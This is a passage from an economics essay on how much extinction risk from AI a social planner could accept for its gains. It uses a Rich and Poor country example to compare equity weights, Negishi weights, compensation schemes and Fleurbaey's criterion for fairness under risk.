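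Bressler and Heal cite a better test from Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who argued in 1996 that analysts should ask whether compensation is likely, not whether it is possible. If it is unlikely, the planner has to choose between $400 billion for people who live on $40,000 and $100 billion for people who live on $8,000, and equity weights are one way to make that choice.

### Harberger's objection

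Arnold Harberger (1978) made the best-known case against distributional weights. According to *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), he objected that weights differing too much between people could justify very inefficient projects, and that using weights can lead to tax rates that fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair. The objection about tax rates has little force between countries, because they share no income tax, but the objection about inefficiency is serious.

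As Okun's leaky bucket showed, equity weights at γ = 2 allow up to 96% of a transfer to be lost. With AI, the loss can be a risk of extinction. If an AI system brings Poor $400 billion a year, the same weights allow a 1.8% risk of extinction, which people in Rich would have to be paid $4.3 trillion a year to accept. Rich therefore bears a cost of almost $11 for every dollar that Poor gains.

Now suppose it cost Rich $2 to get $1 to Poor. Rich could then give Poor the same $400 billion by spending $800 billion, with no risk of extinction. People in both countries would prefer that to the AI, so a planner who approved the AI because of its benefits to Poor would be making a mistake.

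This suggests that the equity weight on a dollar to a poor person should never exceed the cost of getting a dollar to them in some other way. *Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2019) estimates weights of this kind for the United States, using all American income tax returns for 2012. The weights are proportional to what it costs the government to provide an extra dollar to people at a given income, including the economic distortions that the transfer causes. An analyst who disagrees with the tax system can still use these weights, because they only compare a project with the cost of getting the same result through taxes.

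There is no world tax system from which to estimate such weights for Rich and Poor. Foreign aid is the nearest substitute. If 79% of it is lost, delivering a dollar costs about $4.80, slightly less than Poor's weight of 5 at γ = 1. Harberger's objection would then barely lower the weight at γ = 1, but would cut it from 25 to less than 5 at γ = 2. These aid figures are weak evidence, and a well-run programme of cash payments might deliver a dollar for much less.

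But the limit makes sense only if someone will make the transfer. If Rich could get a dollar to Poor for $2 but refuses to, a project that costs Rich $3 for each dollar of benefit to Poor isn't wasteful compared with any available alternative. Lowering Poor's weight because of a transfer that won't happen repeats the mistake of the Kaldor–Hicks test, which counts compensation even if nobody pays it.

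### Negishi weights

Many climate models instead handle the lack of transfers with Negishi weights, which offset differences in marginal utility so that the existing distribution of income counts as optimal. The economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities gives the same result as competitive markets if each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility.

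In the two-country example, a person's Negishi weight is c^γ. It multiplies their utility, whereas an equity weight multiplies their dollars. The utility of a person in Rich counts five times as much as that of a person in Poor at γ = 1, and 25 times as much at γ = 2.

Modellers adopted these weights to stop models with several regions from redistributing income. Without them, a model that maximises the sum of everyone's utility will move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, whether or not the climate is changing. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) quotes one group of modellers who feared that, without them, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

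In the usual procedure, as Stanton describes it, modellers first run the model without weights and without letting regions trade or send each other money. They calculate each region's marginal utility in each period, take the inverse as its weight, and run the model again. A dollar then adds the same amount to total weighted welfare wherever it goes, so the model does not move money between regions. The weights also produce a single global carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars.

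For Rich and Poor at γ = 2, they have this effect on the value of a year of life:

| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a year of life | 6 | 2 |
| Negishi weight | 1 | 0.04 |
| Weighted utility | 6 | 0.08 |

A year of life in Poor therefore counts for 1/75 of a year in Rich, the ratio of $3,200 to $240,000. The acceptable risk for a gain of $400 billion is 0.16% whichever country receives the gain, as it is with unweighted dollars.

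Bressler and Heal prove that any policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test exactly when it raises the Negishi-weighted total. So an analyst who adds up unweighted dollars, knowing that nobody will pay compensation, in effect gives more weight to the welfare of the rich.

That is the main ethical criticism of Negishi weights. Another is that they allow for diminishing marginal utility over time but not between countries, which is inconsistent. The weights are also easy to miss, because modellers often describe them in technical terms, such as equalising the shadow price of capital. Weights that change from period to period can also distort the model. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that they alter how much each region saves in a way that nobody's preferences justify.

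One defence is that Negishi weights were meant as a shortcut for simulating what markets would do, not as ethical weights. William Nordhaus, who used them in his RICE model, has said that such a calculation has no compelling ethical meaning if the distribution of income is unacceptable. This is a good reason to use the weights in a forecast, but not to use them to decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable, because that is an ethical question.

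The other defence repeats the argument for transfers, that if governments can fix the distribution separately, modellers can look for the efficient policy and leave fairness to others. Lang replies that the efficient policy itself generally depends on who has the money, because richer people will pay more to avoid harm. The same is true of AI. If transfers gave everyone in Rich and Poor $14,400, a year of life would be worth about $21,900 to each of them at γ = 2, and the acceptable risk for the $400 billion would be 0.37%, compared with the unweighted figure of 0.16% for today's incomes. The unweighted calculation therefore gives the wrong answer even for a world that later made the transfers.

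Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Stanton's article, adds that good policy should count everyone's utility equally even if global redistribution never happens. Lang shows how a model can do this by treating the absence of transfers as a limit on what the planner can do, while giving everyone's welfare the same weight.

In Lang's simulations with RICE, no money moves between countries. If the planner has to set one carbon price for the world, counting everyone equally raises that price by about 15% compared with Negishi weights. If prices can differ, they are higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights. These effects are much smaller than the eightfold increase that Prest and colleagues found, but Lang addresses a different question, namely which policy is best once its cost to poor countries is included.

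Lang also proves that counting everyone equally raises the single carbon price if and only if the best price for poorer countries is higher than the best price for richer ones. In the RICE model, the best price for Africa is more than twice the best price for the United States.

A similar rule applies to small gains from AI. The unweighted acceptable risk is an average of the risks that Rich and Poor would each accept for their own gains, and equity weights move that average towards Poor's figure. The weights therefore raise the acceptable risk only if people in Poor would accept more risk than people in Rich. At the break-even share of 5%, both countries would accept a 0.16% risk, so the weights have no effect.

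### Paying people to bear a risk of extinction

If Rich did pay compensation, the objection that nobody pays it would no longer apply. For extinction, though, Rich would have to pay in advance, because nobody would be alive to receive the money afterward.

Suppose an AI system carries a one-time 0.5% risk of extinction and brings Poor no gain. To be as well off as without the AI, each person in Poor would need about $16 a year at γ = 2 and about $180 at γ = 1. If the value of survival is instead based on a VSL with an elasticity of 1.5 or 1, each would need about $110 or $240. A person in Rich would need about $1,200 at either γ.

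Rich could easily afford to compensate Poor if the gains were large. If the AI brought Rich $2 trillion a year, compensation would cost $64 billion at γ = 2 and about $700 billion at γ = 1. The remaining gain would still be enough for people in Rich to accept the risk to themselves.

Rich may stop making annual payments once the danger has passed, because it will have the gains and no longer need Poor's agreement. People in Poor would therefore be wise to ask for the money up front. At an interest rate of 2%, $16 a year for ever is worth $800 per person today, or $3.2 trillion in total, which is about 8% of a year's consumption in Rich. At γ = 1 the figure is $9,000 per person, or $36 trillion, which is 90% of a year's consumption and more than most governments would pay before seeing any gains.

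In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". He later said he meant it sarcastically. Bressler and Heal point out that even this trade would be better for poor countries than carbon emissions are, because a country can refuse to take waste unless it is paid enough, while rich countries emit carbon without asking or paying poor ones.

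A low price can be fair because money does more good in Poor, so a small sum can make up for a large loss. If a year of life has a utility of 6 in both countries, each person in Poor would need $48 a year at γ = 2, which would add as much to their well-being as $1,200 adds in Rich. Banning the payment to protect people in Poor would leave them facing the danger without the money.

But the price is low partly because people in Poor are poor. With equal incomes of $14,400, everyone would ask for about $110 at γ = 2, seven times as much as people in Poor ask for now. At the minimum price, Poor also gets no share of the benefit. If Rich gains $2 trillion and each country receives only enough to make up for the danger, about $690 billion is left over. Dividing that equally among all five billion people would raise the payment per person in Poor from $16 to about $154.

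The bigger problem is that people in Poor can't refuse the risk. A country can avoid waste by turning down the shipment, but one that turns down $16 per person still faces the risk if Rich goes ahead. Even a generous payment would therefore be compensation for a risk they hadn't agreed to. It would still be much better than nothing, and it would be close to fair if Poor's governments had a real say in whether the AI went ahead and how much their people received.

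### Proposals to share AI's gains

Several existing proposals would move some of AI's gains to poorer countries, although none is designed as payment for a risk of extinction.

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text AI companies charge for. With a 10% tax, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used them. The tax would cover only services to final users, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. Because the tax depends on where people use AI, companies couldn't avoid it by running their models in a low-tax country.

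A worldwide token tax would give poor countries some revenue from an industry they don't host, but probably not much. If spending on AI follows the value of the time it saves, Fan and Nguyen's estimates imply that countries outside the high-income group, excluding China, would collect about 4% of the revenue.

The tax might not transfer money from Rich. *Position* acknowledges that companies may pass it on in higher prices, which could push out users who can barely afford the service. People in Poor would then be paying their own government, and only the part of the tax that comes out of the companies' profits would move money between countries.

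The tax would also be hard to enforce. Governments don't yet have a reliable way to check how many tokens a company has processed without access to the inside of its models, and when a business runs an open model on its own computers, there is no bill to tax. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. *Position* suggests that a group of countries could adopt the tax together, which would make it harder to block.

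The Windfall Clause proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. This could suit Poor well, since the commitment would pay out when AI had succeeded and the catastrophe had not happened. But the size of the transfer would depend on profits, which currently seem to be a small part of AI's total gains, and on how much of the money went to poor countries.

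*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) treats the clause as one example of benefit-sharing, meaning any effort to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or social benefits. It describes the historical record as mixed. For instance, countries that supplied genetic material for medical research have usually failed to get a share of the resulting products, despite several international agreements.

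Wiaterek and Snoeij see four obstacles to doing better with AI. Governments treat it as a national security matter, countries have no common rules for sharing it, companies see little profit in poor markets, and many poor countries lack the skills and infrastructure to use it. Competition between the United States and China could lead both to share AI to gain influence, which might bring benefits quickly but leave the recipients dependent. Wiaterek and Snoeij think large markets may have some bargaining power. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in April 2025.

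As of October 2026, no government or company appears to be under a binding obligation to send poor countries a substantial share of AI's gains. The token tax is a research proposal, and Wiaterek and Snoeij described benefit-sharing as an emerging field. A planner deciding today shouldn't assume that any of these schemes will pay out.

### What a credible transfer would change

A transfer tied to one AI system changes who receives the gains, but not the equity weights. Suppose Rich gains $400 billion and makes a binding promise to pass on 10%, or $10 a year for each person in Poor. At γ = 2, the weighted acceptable risk rises from 0.07% to 0.24%, because Poor's $40 billion counts as $1 trillion. If the planner thinks Rich has only a one-in-four chance of keeping its promise, the expected transfer is $10 billion and the acceptable risk is 0.11%.

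At γ = 2, Jones's formula implies a break-even share of 5%, so an expected transfer of $20 billion is enough to raise the weighted answer to the unweighted one. The better-supported values of survival in Poor imply a break-even share of 26% to 44%, so Rich would have to transfer $104 billion to $176 billion. The 10% promise would then be far too small, even if Rich were certain to keep it.

A permanent system of transfers would change the weights. Suppose Rich regularly sends money to Poor and adjusts the amount whenever Poor gains or loses. If it costs Rich $2 to deliver a dollar, an extra dollar of income in Poor saves Rich $2, and a lost dollar costs Rich $2 to replace. The right weight on a dollar in Poor is then 2, even if γ alone would imply a higher weight. The table shows the acceptable risk for the $400 billion at different delivery costs, using Jones's formula at γ = 2.

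| Cost to Rich of delivering $1 to Poor | Weight on a dollar in Poor | Acceptable risk if Rich gains | Acceptable risk if Poor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| $2 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| $5 | 5 | 0.13% | 0.66% |
| No transfers | 25 | 0.07% | 1.8% |

Using unweighted dollars is right only in the top row, where Rich can deliver money at no extra cost and does so. The transfers would also have to be large enough to replace whatever Poor lost. An aid budget of $50 per person could make up for a bad harvest, but not for AI wiping out a major export industry, and the weight on losses beyond the budget would move back towards 25.

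## Judging a shared risk before and after it resolves

A planner who adds up utilities can calculate each person's expected utility and then add across people, or add up everyone's utility in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes. Both orders give the same answer, so the choice between them has made no difference to Rich and Poor so far.

An ex ante planner judges fairness by people's prospects before a risk resolves, and an ex post planner judges it by how people fare afterwards. The difference matters once a planner gives priority to people whose lives go badly. Mongin and Pivato (2018) make the same distinction about respecting unanimous preferences, which a planner can do before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

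Take two people, Ann and Bob, who each have a utility of 4 if they live and 0 if they die, and three possible dangers:

- Ann dies for certain, and Bob lives.
- A coin decides which of them dies.
- A coin decides whether both die or both live.

Each danger kills one person on average, so a utilitarian ranks them equally. An ex ante planner objects most to the first, because in the other two Ann and Bob have the same chance of dying. To an ex post planner, the first two are alike because each ends with one person dead and the other alive, whereas in the third Ann and Bob either both live or both die.

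### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner has very little room to care about inequality in utility. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) states his theorem as follows. Suppose that the planner and every individual each maximise expected utility, and that the planner prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

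Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, leaving the survivor with a utility of 4 and the other with 0. Each has an expected utility of 2 and would be just as happy with 2 for certain, so a planner who respects their preferences must consider the toss exactly as good as giving both of them 2. However the coin lands, one person gets 4 and the other gets 0, and an impartial planner doesn't care which is which. The planner must therefore consider 4 and 0 as good as 2 and 2, and can't object to the inequality.

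This is a problem only for the extra priority that a prioritarian gives to people with low utility, not for the equity weights used so far, which a utilitarian accepts.

Harsanyi took his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber think it is more accurate to say that the theorem shows a conflict between rationality, respect for people's preferences and equity. Anyone who wants some of each has to weaken at least one of them.

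In 1967 Peter Diamond criticized the rationality condition. Suppose one dose of medicine would save either Ann or Bob. A utilitarian is indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin to decide who gets it, since one of them survives either way. Diamond objected that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Bob a chance.

Most people probably agree with him, but if Ann wins the toss, her prospects are again much better than Bob's, so a planner who cares about equal prospects seems to have a reason to keep tossing. One reply is that the planner can take into account that Bob has already had his chance. Another, from the philosopher John Broome, is to count having had a fair chance as part of how well a person's life goes. Then 4 and 0 after a lottery is a different outcome from 4 and 0 without one, and the planner can prefer the lottery without breaking any rule of rationality.

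Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber extend the ex post approach to include such considerations. They find that this widens the range of possible criteria but leaves the same basic dilemma. Diamond's objection matters less than usual for extinction, because everyone already faces an equal chance of dying. It does apply to the gains if Rich is sure to get them and Poor has no chance of getting them.

### Two ways to go wrong

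The ex ante approach can lead a planner to approve something that is certain to turn out badly by the planner's own standards. Suppose two equally large countries both have a utility of 4 per person. A new AI system, which carries no risk of death, will make one of them dominant, and nobody can tell which. People in the winning country will have a utility of 6 and people in the losing one 2.2. Everyone's expected utility rises from 4 to 4.1, so an ex ante planner approves.

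If the planner gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's utility, the average square root is 2 without the AI and 1.97 with it, whichever country wins. A planner who approves the AI therefore knows in advance that they will regret it. Fleurbaey makes the same point about a change in climate that would benefit either high or low latitudes and greatly harm the other.

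The obvious ex post alternative is to take the square root of each person's utility in every outcome, add these up, and average over outcomes. This avoids the regret but makes the planner too cautious. Suppose everybody lives in Rich and has a utility of 6, and an AI that doubles consumption would raise it to 6.5. Each person would accept up to a 7.7% risk of extinction for that, but the planner would accept only 3.9%. Everyone is identical, wants the same thing and will end up equal whatever happens, so there is no inequality to justify overruling them.

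### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, a working paper that came out as a journal article in 2010, proposes a criterion that avoids both mistakes. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the equally distributed equivalent, measured here in utility instead of consumption. A standard formula is

e = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(u_N)] / N )

where φ is the function that gives priority to the worse off and φ⁻¹ reverses it. With the square root, the planner averages the square roots and then squares the result. If Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, the average square root is 1, and so is e. The planner then multiplies each outcome's e by its probability and adds up:

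value = p₁·e₁ + p₂·e₂ + …

The argument for this formula needs only three premises:

- If one option leads to a better result than another in every possible outcome, it is the better option.
- If an option leaves everybody equal in every outcome, the planner should respect the risks people want to take.
- If there is no risk and everybody is better off, that is an improvement.

The third premise guarantees that every outcome has an equally distributed equivalent. The first allows the planner to replace each outcome with that equivalent without changing the value of the option. Everyone is then equal in every outcome, so they all face the same gamble. The second premise requires the planner to rank such gambles by expected utility, which gives the formula. Utilitarianism also satisfies the premises, as the special case in which φ gives no priority to anyone.

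The table applies the criteria to Ann and Bob, using square-root priority in the last three columns. Each figure is the utility that would be equally good if both had it for certain.

| Danger | Utilitarian | Ex ante | Ex post sum | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin decides which one dies | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each has a separate coin | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
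| One coin decides whether both die | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last column distinguishes the three dangers that give Ann and Bob equal chances. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a danger certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody.

Fleurbaey's criterion overrides unanimous preferences in one kind of case. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between a coin toss that kills one of them and a utility of 2 for certain, but a planner who follows Fleurbaey prefers the certainty. He argues that their indifference rests on ignorance. If they knew how the coin would land, one of them would object strongly to the toss, and economists normally favour informed preferences over uninformed ones.

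That defence is especially strong for AI, where people disagree about the facts. Imagine that AI will double consumption in one of the two countries, and that the people of each are sure it will be theirs. At γ = 2, people in Rich would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.7% and people in Poor up to 56%, so everyone would accept a risk of 5%. But one of the two countries is wrong, and its people would be accepting a 5% chance of death for no benefit. Mongin and Pivato explain that a planner can endorse the ex ante and ex post criteria together when the probabilities are known, but not under uncertainty, and the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't known.

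### Equal risks and mass death

Many people will think the bottom row of the table is backwards, because they consider it worse for everyone to die together than for the same expected number of deaths to be spread out.

Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a preference for avoiding many deaths at once conflicts with sharing risks fairly, a point Fleurbaey takes up. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent risks of death that add up to 20%. If each bears 10%, there is a 1% chance that both die. If Ann bears the whole 20%, that chance is zero. So a planner who mainly wants to avoid many deaths at once will put the whole risk on one person, and sharing it equally means accepting a higher chance that both die.

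The conflict is just as strong with more people. Jones's planner, who adds up utilities, treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Under Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root, the certain deaths are worse. If everyone starts with the same utility, a 10% chance of extinction is only as bad as the certain death of 5.1% of people chosen at random. In the two countries, that is about 260 million deaths, compared with an average of 500 million from a 10% chance of extinction.

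Fleurbaey calls the opposite intuition an illusion. He suggests that people fear a shared catastrophe because they imagine it also destroying later generations, whereas his population already includes everyone who matters. For a given level of risk to each person, a danger that kills either everyone or no one also has the lowest chance of causing any deaths.

This reply is convincing for Ann and Bob but much less so for extinction, which does prevent later generations from existing. Fleurbaey's criterion is a fair way to compare dangers to a given group of people, but his model has a fixed population, so it can't represent the loss of future generations, which many people consider the worst thing about extinction.

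### The acceptable risk for Rich and Poor

For a given population, the criteria apply directly to the two-country example. At γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 6.5 in Rich and from 2 to 4.5 in Poor. Before any doubling, the square roots of each person's utility sum to √6 + 4√2, or 8.106, in billions. This sum rises to 8.206 if consumption doubles only in Rich, and to 11.035 if it doubles in both.

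When only Rich gains, an ex post planner who adds up square roots accepts a risk of 1 − 8.106/8.206, or 1.2%. The other two kinds of prioritarian planner square that ratio and accept a risk of 2.4%.

| Criterion | Only Rich doubles | Only Poor doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.4% | 42% | 43% |
| Ex ante, square root | 2.4% | 45% | 46% |
| Fleurbaey, square root | 2.4% | 45% | 46% |
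| Ex post sum of square roots | 1.2% | 26% | 27% |

Like an equity weight, priority to the worse off makes the planner more cautious when Rich gains and slightly bolder when Poor gains, under both the ex ante criterion and Fleurbaey's.

The ex ante criterion and Fleurbaey's give identical answers because everyone dies together. A risk δ of extinction multiplies each person's expected utility by the same factor, 1 − δ. An ex ante planner can factor this out, so the value is 1 − δ times the equally distributed equivalent of the good outcome. Fleurbaey's criterion gives the same value, because the good outcome has probability 1 − δ and the outcome in which everyone is dead is worth zero.

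The two criteria give different rankings when some people survive. A 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people both cut everyone's expected utility by a tenth, so an ex ante planner is indifferent between them. Under Fleurbaey's criterion, the second is worse because it creates inequality between those who die and those who survive.

The exact match also depends on using a power of utility, such as the square root, but Fleurbaey describes another family of criteria that match without one. The planner leaves utilities untransformed and weights each by its rank in the outcome, with the largest weight on the worst off. This planner respects individuals' expected utilities as long as nobody overtakes anybody else in any outcome. Extinction meets this condition because people in Rich are better off than people in Poor if the AI works and equal to them if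 it fails. If utility in Poor gets twice the weight of utility in Rich, the acceptable risk is 2.2% when only Rich's consumption doubles and 48% when both countries' consumption doubles.

At the extreme, the planner considers only the worst-off person. No benefit to Rich alone could then justify any risk, but doubling consumption in both countries would justify a 56% risk, the same as people in Poor would accept for themselves.

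The dispute between ex ante and ex post fairness therefore hardly matters for the extinction of a fixed population. The gap between 46% and 27% comes instead from adding the planner's own dislike of risk to everyone else's. Unless there is an independent reason for that extra caution, 46% is the better figure for square-root priority.

### The utility of the dead

Fleurbaey's criterion has a serious drawback, which he acknowledges. The planner can't assess a risk by looking only at the people it affects.

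Suppose Bob has a utility of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can swap her own certain 2 for an even chance of 4.02 or 0.02. It seems natural to let her gamble, since her expected utility rises to 2.02 and Bob isn't affected. It also seems natural that they shouldn't swap a certain 2 each for an even chance that both get 2.98 or both get 0.98, because that lowers each person's expected utility to 1.98. So Ann's gamble must be better than the shared one.

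But the two options can also be compared outcome by outcome. If the coin lands well, either one person gets 4.02 and the other gets 2, or both get 2.98. If it lands badly, either one gets 0.02 and the other gets 2, or both get 0.98. With the square root, the equal distribution is better in both cases, so the shared gamble should be better, which contradicts the first conclusion. Fleurbaey proves that a planner who always respects the gambles of an affected group can avoid such contradictions only by giving up aversion to inequality and becoming a utilitarian.

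The dead are the largest group that no future risk can affect. Under Fleurbaey's criterion, the risk of an AI catastrophe that people accept today can depend on how well the ancient Romans lived. For a doubling of consumption in both countries, including 5 billion dead people with a utility of 1 each lowers the acceptable risk from 46% to 37%. Including 100 billion lowers it to 28%, close to the 27% under the ex post sum. Including all of human history therefore brings back most of the excessive caution that Fleurbaey's criterion was meant to remove.

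Leaving out the dead restores the 46%, but then the evaluation depends on when it is made, because people who count today will be left out once they die. Fleurbaey thinks this would rarely cause problems in practice. He also argues that it isn't absurd to compare future people with past ones. Under the rank-based criteria, later generations can take any risk as long as they stay better off than their ancestors even in the worst case, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability.

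That defence works better for economic decline than for extinction, because the worst case in extinction is always below what the ancestors had. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, looked for a version of the criterion that ignores the dead and still objects to inequality. They found that the planner must either be utilitarian or use a formula that multiplies instead of adding.

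### When people differ in their attitude to risk

The two-country example uses the same utility function to describe the risks that people would take and to measure how well off they are. One function may not suit both purposes, because a cautious person and a bold one with the same income, needs and tastes might be equally well off even though they would choose different gambles.

In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber separate the measure of well-being from people's attitudes to risk. The planner first uses one measure of well-being to find the equally distributed equivalent in each outcome. Replacing each outcome with its equivalent gives an imaginary gamble in which everyone is always equal. The planner then evaluates this gamble with a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, which reflect their actual attitudes to risk.

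Fleurbaey and Zuber add two conditions to determine the weights, which remain open. The planner must also respect unanimous preferences between an equal gamble and a certain but unequal outcome, and must ignore attitudes to risk when there is no risk. Together with their other assumptions, these conditions require the planner to consider only the worst-off person in each outcome and to judge the gamble as the most cautious person would. If even one person in Rich or Poor judged gambles by the square root of the usual utility, the acceptable risk for doubling consumption in both countries would fall from 56% to 33%.

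Fleurbaey and Zuber also apply their approach to preventing a catastrophe that strikes a later generation. Suppose there is one person in each generation, and an unlikely catastrophe would halve the later person's consumption. With log utility, a utilitarian would have the earlier person give up 0.69% of their consumption to cut the catastrophe's probability by one percentage point. For a planner with a higher inequality aversion of 2, the sacrifice rises to 0.81% if both people would otherwise consume the same amount, because the catastrophe would make the later person worse off than the earlier one. If the later person would otherwise be four times as rich, it falls to 0.23%, because even after the catastrophe they would have twice as much as the earlier person.

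All this assumes that the planner knows who will exist and what they will want. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, drop that assumption and find that no criterion can meet even minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for people's preferences about risk. They explore three ways to avoid this result.

**Giving up respect for preferences about risk.** The planner finds the equally distributed equivalent in each outcome and then applies their own attitude to risk. This keeps fairness and rationality, but the choice of attitude is arbitrary because nothing about the people affected determines which is right. For the doubling in both countries, a planner who is neutral towards risks to the equivalent level of utility accepts a risk of 46%, and one who takes its square root first accepts 27%.

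**Giving up expected utility for society as a whole.** The planner replaces each person's gamble with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed outcome that person would consider just as good, and then judges how fairly these are distributed. This respects everyone's attitude to risk but can make the planner inconsistent. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020), a paper on a related impossibility, gives an example. A cautious person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, with a certainty equivalent of 22,500. A person who doesn't mind risk has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000, with a certainty equivalent of 23,000. The planner rates the second person as better off, although that person will have less money however the risk turns out.

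A planner who reasons like this might approve an expensive education programme that makes future people less cautious, because it raises their certainty equivalents. Once the risk has resolved, only the cost remains, so the planner would be adopting a policy they know they will later want to cancel. Fleurbaey and Zuber reasonably consider this the least appealing solution to their 2020 puzzle.

A planner can use people's attitudes to risk to compare how well off they are, even when there is no risk. The planner can then use expected utility and still respect a version of people's preferences. But two people with the same certain income may count as unequally well off just because one is more cautious. In their work on social risk, Fleurbaey and Zuber warn that this can justify transfers that increase income inequality.

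The calculations for Rich and Poor use this third approach, but the drawback doesn't appear because everyone has the same utility function. It would appear if people in Poor were more or less cautious than people in Rich with the same income.

### People who may never be born

None of these criteria settles how much it matters that, after extinction, future people will never exist. Simply applying Fleurbaey's formula to whoever is alive in each outcome doesn't work. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives an example with two possible states of the world. Ann exists with a utility of 1 in the first state and is never born in the second. Bob exists in both. One option gives him a utility of 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, and the other gives him 9 and 1.

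If the states are equally likely, the second option is better for Bob and makes no difference to Ann. But with the square root, Fleurbaey's formula gives 4 for the first option and 2.5 for the second, because in the second option Bob is lucky in the state where Ann is alive and worse off than him. The paper uses such principles, which concern only people who are certain to exist, to argue for adding up everybody's expected utility.

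How much the unborn matter to an AI decision also depends on what would happen without AI. In the two-country example, the length of the future doesn't change the acceptable risk as long as every generation shares in the gains. Suppose instead that later generations would reach the doubled level of consumption even without AI, so that AI only helps people alive now. A utilitarian who ignores the unborn would accept a 43% risk for a doubling of consumption in both countries. Counting one future generation of the same size cuts this to 21%, and counting nine cuts it to 4.3%.

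Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, build the value of future people into a model where warming can lead to extinction. They measure welfare as

W = N^(β−1) × Σ [u(c) − u(c̄)]

where N is the number of people who ever live and the sum runs over all of them. The planner takes the expected value of W over the possible dates of extinction, without any further discounting of later generations.

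The parameter β sets how much population size matters. At β = 1 the planner cares about total welfare, and at β = 0 about the average. A second generation of the same size as the first and just as well off would add 100% to welfare at β = 1, 41% at β = 0.5 and nothing at β = 0. A planner with β = 0 would therefore see no loss if humanity died out after the first generation.

The other parameter, c̄, is a consumption threshold. With β = 1, a new person adds to welfare if they consume more than c̄ and reduces it if they consume less. This is particularly awkward for Poor, because with Jones's formula at γ = 2 and a threshold of $10,000, each future person there subtracts 1 unit a year, while each future person in Rich adds 3. Since Poor has four times as many people, the planner would prefer no further generations to more at today's incomes.

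Méjean and colleagues show that greater aversion to inequality can make a planner either more or less willing to pay to prevent extinction. It reduces the welfare gained from extra people who live well above the threshold, but it also reduces the welfare lost when people who are already comfortable consume less. In their simulations, low aversion to inequality usually favours the most ambitious climate policy, though in some cases high aversion does. They also find that the risk of extinction affects the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage does.

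With their formula and β = 1, whether greater inequality aversion (a higher γ) raises or lowers spending can depend on which country pays. Suppose the threshold is $5,000 and future people would consume $400,000 a year. At γ = 1, a person alive today in either country should give up about 4.4% of a year's consumption to raise the chance of one extra year of such a life by one percentage point. At γ = 2, the figure is 7.9% for a person in Rich but only 1.6% for a person in Poor. A planner who becomes more averse to inequality should therefore ask Rich to spend more on preventing extinction and Poor to spend less.

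## Catastrophes with survivors and unequal damage

When a catastrophe kills everyone in Rich and Poor, only the gains from taking the risk can be unequal between the two countries. But many AI disasters would leave survivors, and then the damage could be unequal too.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review written for governments, covers several routes to such a disaster. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report finds that AI systems can lower the barriers to creating biological and chemical threats, but that there is substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk, because such weapons are hard to produce in practice. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, an Australian government summary, lists cyberattacks as a malicious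 use and also lists malfunctions and wider effects such as labour market disruption. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the report calls for stronger critical infrastructure.

### Who loses most

Evidence on how such losses would divide between countries has to come from other disasters, such as COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with 81% in middle-income countries, 15% in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. The low-income figure is uncertain because the poorest countries have unreliable death records. Their young populations also probably protected them from a virus that mostly killed the old, but an engineered virus might kill the young as well. The World Bank found that income losses, by contrast, were proportionally larger for the poor. The poorest 40% of the world's people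 lost about 4% of their income in 2020, twice the percentage loss of the richest fifth.

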